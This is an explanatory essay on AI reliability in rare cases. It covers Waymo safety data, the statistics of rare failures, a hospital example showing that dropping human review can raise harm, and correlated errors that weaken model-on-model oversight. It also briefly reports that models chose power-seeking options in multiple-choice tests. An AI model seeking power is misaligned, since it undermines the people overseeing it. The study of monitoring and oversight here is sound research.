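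Serious crashes are rare, and they fell by a larger factor than injury crashes as a whole. There were only three, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, and Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it has the police report. But serious crashes can happen in ordinary scenes. Waymo lists speeding, impaired or distracted driving and unbelted passengers among the top causes of fatal crashes. Software doesn't get drunk or distracted by a phone, so it will avoid many of these crashes even if it handles strange scenes poorly.

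Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles, the same reduction that an earlier update reported over 170 million. Both figures are cumulative, so the last 50 million miles seem to have been about as safe, relative to human driving, as the earlier ones. The trend is hard to interpret because the mix of cities changed over this period.

Outside studies mostly agree that the cars crash less than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers' rate. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a later period and leave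 out minor crashes. Waymo has driven only 21 million miles in Austin even now, so the institute probably had few Austin miles to study.

Some critics object to what the statistics leave out. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The Verge Today describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the crash reports companies must file.

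### Closed lanes on the freeway

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

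A traffic break is a deceptive-surface case because drivers usually respond to a slow vehicle on a freeway by overtaking it. Similarly, a closed lane may look like an unusually empty one. Neither scene should have surprised Waymo. A year earlier, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had presented a Waymo collection of unusual driving scenes whose eleven categories include construction zones and special vehicles. Knowing that a kind of scene exists is evidently not enough to make a car handle every version of it.

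The regulator's order was much broader than the scenes that prompted it, covering all freeway driving under both Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including three outside California (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). These restrictions keep the cars away from the danger without improving their driving.

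The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo might improve how the car recognizes cones and barriers, or it might take a more general approach and make the car hold back whenever a road doesn't look as expected. The general approach would also help with scenes nobody has listed, but it could make the car stop needlessly. Waymo had already halted freeway rides once in 2026 over safety problems, so whatever it changed before resuming them did not prevent the new incidents.

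None of these incidents affect the 82% figure, which leaves out freeways and counts only crashes.

### The curse of rarity

Driving more miles does less to fix such failures than one might expect, for two reasons that Liu and Feng (2024) call the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

The first is that ordinary driving drowns out the useful examples. Training decides how to adjust a network's parameters by averaging the adjustments that many examples call for. Suppose that only a share ρ of the examples is dangerous, and that the adjustments from the ordinary ones cancel out on average. The ordinary examples then contribute only noise. If each of them also calls for adjustments as large as a dangerous one does, Liu and Feng prove that

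variance with all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with the ordinary examples' adjustments set to zero

If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times larger. Variance falls in proportion to the number of examples averaged, so training would need at least a million times as many examples to get an equally clear signal.

This is close to a worst case. Liu and Feng say the assumption of equally large adjustments fits best at the beginning of training. Later, a network that has mastered empty streets should hardly adjust to them. Huang and colleagues saw this in their wide networks. Once a network had learned the common tasks, they stopped interfering with rare ones.

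The second reason is that examples of mistakes become rarer as the cars improve. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. Its engineers get 400 mistakes a week to learn from. After a tenfold improvement they get 40, and after another they get four. Unless the fleet grows, collecting the same number of examples takes ten times as long after each tenfold improvement. Language models don't have this problem with rare facts, which stay in the training text however well the model learns them.

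Liu and Feng propose three remedies: collecting or generating more dangerous examples, building models that reason better from few examples, and preventing dangerous situations, for instance by driving defensively. They note that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Waymo's record suggests that the rarity of dangerous events slows progress without stopping it, at least for the dangers that cause most crashes.

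### Waymo's experiments on data, difficulty and scale

Xu and colleagues measured how rarely unusual scenes occur. An automatic filter picked out 6,888 of 6.39 million miles of driving, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found, leaving roughly 0.03% of the driving.

Random test scenes contain few rare events. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that these scenes give an unbiased average but little information about difficult situations. Waymo's researchers therefore trained a separate model to predict, from a recording, whether a planning program would have a collision or near miss when it drove the same scene in simulation.

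Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, used these difficulty scores to choose training data. In about half of a random sample of their recordings, nobody else on the road was moving. A driving model trained on 10% of the data did as well as one trained on everything. When that 10% was chosen to favour difficult scenes, the model had 15% fewer collisions than the one trained on everything.

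In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) went further and reported failures separately by difficulty. A failure means a collision or leaving the road in a ten-second simulation. They compared two ways of imitating human drivers with a method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning, which penalizes the model for getting too close to other vehicles or the road's edge. The table shows the failure rates for models trained on the hardest 10% of scenes.

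| Training method | Hardest 1% of scenes | Hardest 10% | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Compared with simple imitation, the combined method cut failures by a factor of 2.2 on the hardest scenes and 1.3 overall. Compared with the better form of imitation, it cut failures by 38% on the hardest scenes and brought no gain overall. So a change in training can reduce errors on hard cases more than on ordinary ones. But the combined model covered only 88% of the distance that the human drivers did, compared with 97% for the better imitator. The columns come from different sets of recordings, so comparisons within a column are safer. This difference may also be why some models seem to fail more often on all scenes than on the hardest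 10%.

These experiments did not vary model size, but Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) did in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 Waymo models, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on up to 447,000 hours of human driving. Errors in predicting how road users would move fell roughly as a power law in training compute, towards a level that more compute might not remove. Failures in simulation fell in a similar way.

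Baniodeh and colleagues report separate trends for Waymo's own car, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but not for rare scenes. They also count driving much faster or slower than the human did as a simulated failure, so total failures could fall without any change in collisions. They found that the best driving model for a given amount of compute is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needs more data. They suspect this is partly because uncommon kinds of driving take so many examples to learn.

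More data may not be enough if the model only imitates. In an outside study, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), imitation models approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. The Waymo studies don't show whether errors on rare scenes shrink as fast as other errors when a driving model grows, because those that varied scale didn't separate out rare scenes, and those that separated out hard scenes didn't vary scale.

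### How many miles it takes to rule something out

If an event happens independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−λn)

If an event happens at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n miles without the event, we can therefore be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n per mile.

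Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

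Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but it doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars have at most a fifth of the human death rate would take nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death, or more than six years at 4 million miles a week. Waymo would change its software many times in those years, so the result would be an average over old and new versions.

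The same formula, adjusted for small numbers, shows what having no failures in one kind of scene would prove. The table assumes that Waymo's cars have encountered the scene as often as its frequency implies and have never failed in it.

| How often the scene occurs | Encounters in 271 million miles | Failure rate that could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 100,000 miles | 2,713 | 0.1% |
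| Once per million miles | 271 | 1.1% |
| Once per 10 million miles | 27 | 10.5% |
| Once per 100 million miles | 3 | 63% |

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars failed in many of the challenging situations that people handle. This argument holds for moderately rare scenes. If a scene that occurs once per million miles always led to an injury, it would have caused 271 injury crashes, more than Waymo's total of 182. But a scene that occurs once per 100 million miles could injure someone every time and add only about three crashes, too few to notice in the total. The low crash rate shows that all such scenes combined have caused limited harm so far, but it can't show that the cars handle any particular one.

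The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Waymo's cars share software, so one faulty update or unforeseen situation could affect many of them on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Millions of uneventful miles beforehand would reveal little about this risk.

Simulation can partly make up for the missing miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other one. But the reconstructions include only situations in which people crashed, so they leave out those that people handle easily and the software doesn't, such as a freeway lane closed for construction.

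## When a more capable system deserves more trust

A better model can leave people worse off if its owners also reduce supervision. Suppose a hospital uses a model on 100,000 cases, 1% of which are atypical, and an error on an atypical case does 50 times as much harm as an error on a typical one. A new model cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.2% on typical cases and from 40% to 30% on atypical ones. Errors fall by 79%, but harm falls by only 31%, because atypical cases cause most of it.

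Now suppose doctors had been reviewing the old model's answers and catching half of its errors on atypical cases but none on typical ones. The hospital stops the reviews because the new model is so much more accurate. In the table, one unit of harm equals the harm from one error on a typical case.

| | Errors that reach patients | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, no review | 2,380 | 21,980 |
| Old model, with review | 2,180 | 11,980 |
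| New model, with review | 348 | 7,698 |
| New model, no review | 498 | 15,198 |

The new model without review makes 77% fewer errors than the old model with review, but does 27% more harm. To do less harm, it would have needed an error rate below about 24% on atypical cases.

The example assumes that doctors never replace a right answer with a wrong one, but this assumption isn't critical. They would have to make that mistake on about 7,500 typical answers, or 150 atypical ones, before reviewing the new model's answers did more harm than good.

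### The case for more trust

Accuracy on hard cases is rising, sometimes quickly. Errors on SimpleBench's trick questions fell to about a sixth of their earlier level in two years, and Huang and colleagues found that wider networks improved most on infrequent tasks. If the hospital's new model had cut the error rate on atypical cases to 20%, patients would have suffered 15% less harm than under the old arrangement, even without the reviews.

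Supporters of wider use also argue that AI systems should be compared with people. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, and Microsoft's researchers compared MAI-DxO with physicians, who made nearly four times as many errors on the very hard cases. Even a model that errs on 30% of atypical patients would be an improvement for a hospital whose doctors err on 40% of them.

This argument is more useful for deciding whether to use a system than for deciding whether to stop checking it. A doctor who makes more mistakes than the model may still catch half of the model's, as long as the two make their mistakes on different patients.

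Some errors can also be caught without human review. Repeated sampling exposes inconsistent answers, and models such as Gemini 4 Carbon now decline most questions they can't answer. Both methods work poorly when a model confidently gives the same wrong answer every time.

### The case for caution

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known critics of treating capability as a substitute for reliability. They co-wrote the agent study in which reliability improved more slowly than accuracy over 24 months. In it, Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right would be reliable, but point out that current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and that researchers move to harder tasks as models improve. Until a model is always right,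 users need to know, besides its accuracy, whether it fails on the same identifiable tasks, which they can avoid giving it, or on different ones from run to run.

They also argue that the standard should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reads its work before it takes effect. The same agent would be unacceptable without that review. On this view, removing review changes the job, so a record earned under supervision doesn't settle whether the system can work unsupervised.

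Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving software team, said in a 2025 interview that each further "nine" of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. Going from 90% to 99.999% would then take four times as much work as going from 90% to 99%. If error instead fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.3, each nine would require a model more than 2,000 times larger, so most of the later nines would have to come from something other than model size.

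Very low failure rates are hard even to measure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes about 10 million runs. They tested three small models on school maths problems built from templates, in which the names and numbers can be changed. On one template, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other.

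The failures were also concentrated in particular cases. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Taking a majority vote over several answers removed the scattered errors but left these. The fraction 2/7 looks ordinary to a person, so a reviewer who checked only strange cases would have missed these failures.

People may also check less well as errors become rarer. Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching pictures for tools missed far more of them when tools were rare. Those experiments didn't involve AI, but doctors reviewing the hospital's new model would be in a similar position, because they would see an error in about one case in 200 instead of one in 42. If their catch rate on atypical errors fell from 50% to 25%, most of the new model's benefit would be lost, and harm would be only 4% lower than under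 the old model even with the reviews kept.

A system that does well is also given harder cases. Waymo's cars did well on city streets and then had trouble with closed lanes on freeways. In the hospital, raising the share of atypical cases from 1% to about 1.5% would cancel the new model's 31% reduction in harm. Giving the model those extra patients may still be right, because whoever treated them instead might do worse. But the total harm would no longer show whether the model had made patients safer.

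The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues found that people often accepted wrong answers even on easy questions, and on Akimitsu's economics problems the models explained their wrong answers as fully as their right ones.

### Using a second model as a check

If people miss errors, another model could do the checking. How much this helps depends on how often both models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

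p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' rates of accepting false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what we would see if the errors were independent.

The table applies the formula to two models that each err on 30% of atypical cases. It assumes that the second model exposes an error whenever it gets the case right.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Both models err | Share of the first model's errors exposed |
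|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.26 | 14.5% | 52% |
| 0.36 | 16.6% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 27.9% | 7% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle values. They had 15 open models judge simple claims and used one method to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. On average, errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At those values, a second model would expose about half of the errors, much as the doctors did in the hospital example.

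Choosing a checker from another family made little difference. With this method, the rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second method, it was slightly higher across families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the checker's accuracy matters at least as much as who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, because the two answers contradict each other. But if both answer no to "smaller" and yes to "larger", the method can't detect their shared error, because the answers are consistent. A model trained to be consistent will mostly make errors that this method can't detect.

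Several studies suggest that stronger models share more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. Similarity between models also affects how they grade each other. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

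*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this trend. Suppose 3% of a test's keys are wrong, and two strong models each err independently on 5% of questions. Both models would be wrong on about 0.25% of questions, so faulty keys would account for more than 90% of their apparent shared errors. That share would be smaller for weaker models, which make many more real errors. The true trend could therefore be weaker than the measured one, though faulty keys can't explain why judges that aren't given the keys favour models similar to themselves.

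*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested five models on 100 multiple-choice questions, each in English and Turkish. Only 23 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. Five questions had more than one wrong answer, and on each of those questions, all the wrong answers were identical. For example, half of the answers to a question about the smallest human chromosome were chromosome 22, which older teaching gave as the smallest, instead of 21.

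The result is less striking than it first appears, because some of the agreement comes from a single model missing the same question in both languages. The published counts imply that such repeats account for 10 of the 23 errors. Three of the five questions produced only two errors each, which could both have come from one model. The other two produced five errors each, so at least three models must have missed each question. The counts therefore show agreement between models on only two questions. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, but it illustrates the worst case for using a second model, in which an outdated fact or a tempting shortcut misleads several models in the same way.

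Adding still more models brings little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation of their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The right answer here was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are matters of opinion. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

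A vote also can't produce an answer that no member gives. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of maths problems, more than twice the share predicted from the similarity between pairs of models. That is only 17 problems, and the true figure may be lower, because a wrong answer key or an overly strict automatic grader would also make every model appear to fail. For checking hard cases, adding a person may help more than adding a tenth model, because people tend to make different mistakes from models. Ollikka and colleagues saw this with pictures of rotated objects.

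### Forecasting failures that testing has not shown

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use the smaller test to predict what would happen at the larger scale.

Their method uses more information than whether the model failed. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model will show the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This probability may be tiny for every request in the test, but it is larger for some than for others. Let p(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. They found that the highest probabilities roughly follow

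−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose one request in a hundred has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and one in a thousand has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. If p is that minimum chance, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third each time the requests become ten times rarer, it reaches about 4.1 for one request in 100,000, so p is about 1.7%. A test of a thousand requests would probably show no failures, yet the developer could use it to predict that about one request in 100,000 would produce the behaviour at least once in every 60 tries or so.

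In tests of chemical and biological misuse, 86% of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72% did. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than too high. The forecasting method also predicted fairly well when a model would choose power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions.

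A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much better than assuming a behaviour never happens because nobody has seen it. The main limitation for atypical cases is that Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. The method can therefore forecast an extreme version of something in the test, but not failures on a kind of patient or road that the test leaves out. They also didn't check forecasts beyond a thousandfold increase, because that would have required millions of requests.

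Kim, Gu and colleagues later looked for the inputs where failures cluster, sampled those more heavily, and then corrected for the oversampling. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than random testing to reach the same precision. Other methods search directly for examples of a rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared them and found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until the behaviour appears, then fine-tuning a copy of the model on those examples. That baseline still needs some examples to start from. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that tests imitating real use have little statistical power when a behaviour is rare enough.

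### Judging safety research

All of these methods need a way to recognise a failure, but in some important roles even experts disagree about the right answer. One is judging research on AI safety, which AI companies hope to automate.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two safety experiment proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test includes only the 92 pairs about which they said they felt strongly. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher.

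With only 92 pairs, though, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 runs out of 20. Fable 5's score is therefore barely distinguishable from luck, and the test is too small to rank models with similar scores.

A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong, a discussion site, objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores.

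A deeper problem is that the test measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it rightly disagreed with them. If a model did reach 77%, that would show it could stand in for one more reviewer, but not that it could catch what the experts miss. The hospital's calculation can't be done for a role like this, because nobody knows the error rates.

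### Selective deferral

Selective deferral falls between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. The system handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Suppose the hospital's new model defers 5% of cases, and the doctors again catch half of the atypical errors they see. The number they catch then depends on how many of the model's atypical errors are among the deferred cases.

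| New model | Cases people review | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| All cases reviewed | 100,000 | 7,698 |
| Deferred cases contain 80% of atypical errors | 5,000 | 9,198 |
| Deferred cases contain 20% of atypical errors | 5,000 | 13,698 |
| No review | 0 | 15,198 |

If deferral works well, the doctors do a twentieth of the work and keep most of the benefit. They may even catch more than half, because errors are less rare among the cases they see. But if the deferral rule picks up less than about 43% of the atypical errors, patients are worse off than they were with the old model and full review, which resulted in 11,980 units of harm.

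A model's confidence can help decide which cases to defer only if it is lower on the cases the model gets wrong. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. A model that is right on 90% of cases and reports 90% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues found a milder version of this problem on GAIA, where recent models' calibration improved but their confidence separated successes from failures no better than before.

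Deceptive cases are a particular problem, since Akimitsu's red herring did the most damage on questions that the models predicted would be easy. A hospital can supplement the model's confidence with its own rules, such as sending a case to a person whenever a second model disagrees, the model's answers change between tries, or the patient belongs to a group in which past errors were common. None of these rules would catch an error that all the models make every time, so the hospital should also send people some cases chosen at random.

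### What would justify removing review

The hospital could have avoided its mistake by measuring how much harm the reviewers were preventing. A simple way is to record every change they make and check later whether it was right. The hospital can also plant known errors among the real cases, as Evans and colleagues planted cancers in radiologists' ordinary workload. If reviewers catch few of the planted errors, the hospital has a reason to improve the review or drop it, but it can't decide between the two from the model's accuracy.

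It would also need separate error rates for atypical cases, which take more data to estimate than one might expect. A random audit of 10,000 cases would include only about 100 atypical ones. If the model erred on 30 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 39%, a range that includes the break-even rate of 24%. Checking 1,000 atypical cases would narrow the range to about 27% to 33% at the same error rate. For rarer kinds of case, the 3/n rule implies that even after 30 cases in a row without an error, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

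The audit has to use cases like those the system will handle unsupervised, and its results no longer apply once the model or its work changes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a supervised trial to real use, as regulators do with aircraft. These levels should be higher where errors would do more harm. They cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a rate far lower than any test of a language model can confirm.

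Review can end for some cases before others. The hospital's doctors caught no errors on typical cases, so they could stop reviewing those immediately without letting more errors through, provided that someone can tell which cases are typical. The model may be bad at this, since it is likely to classify a patient with a disguised disease as typical.
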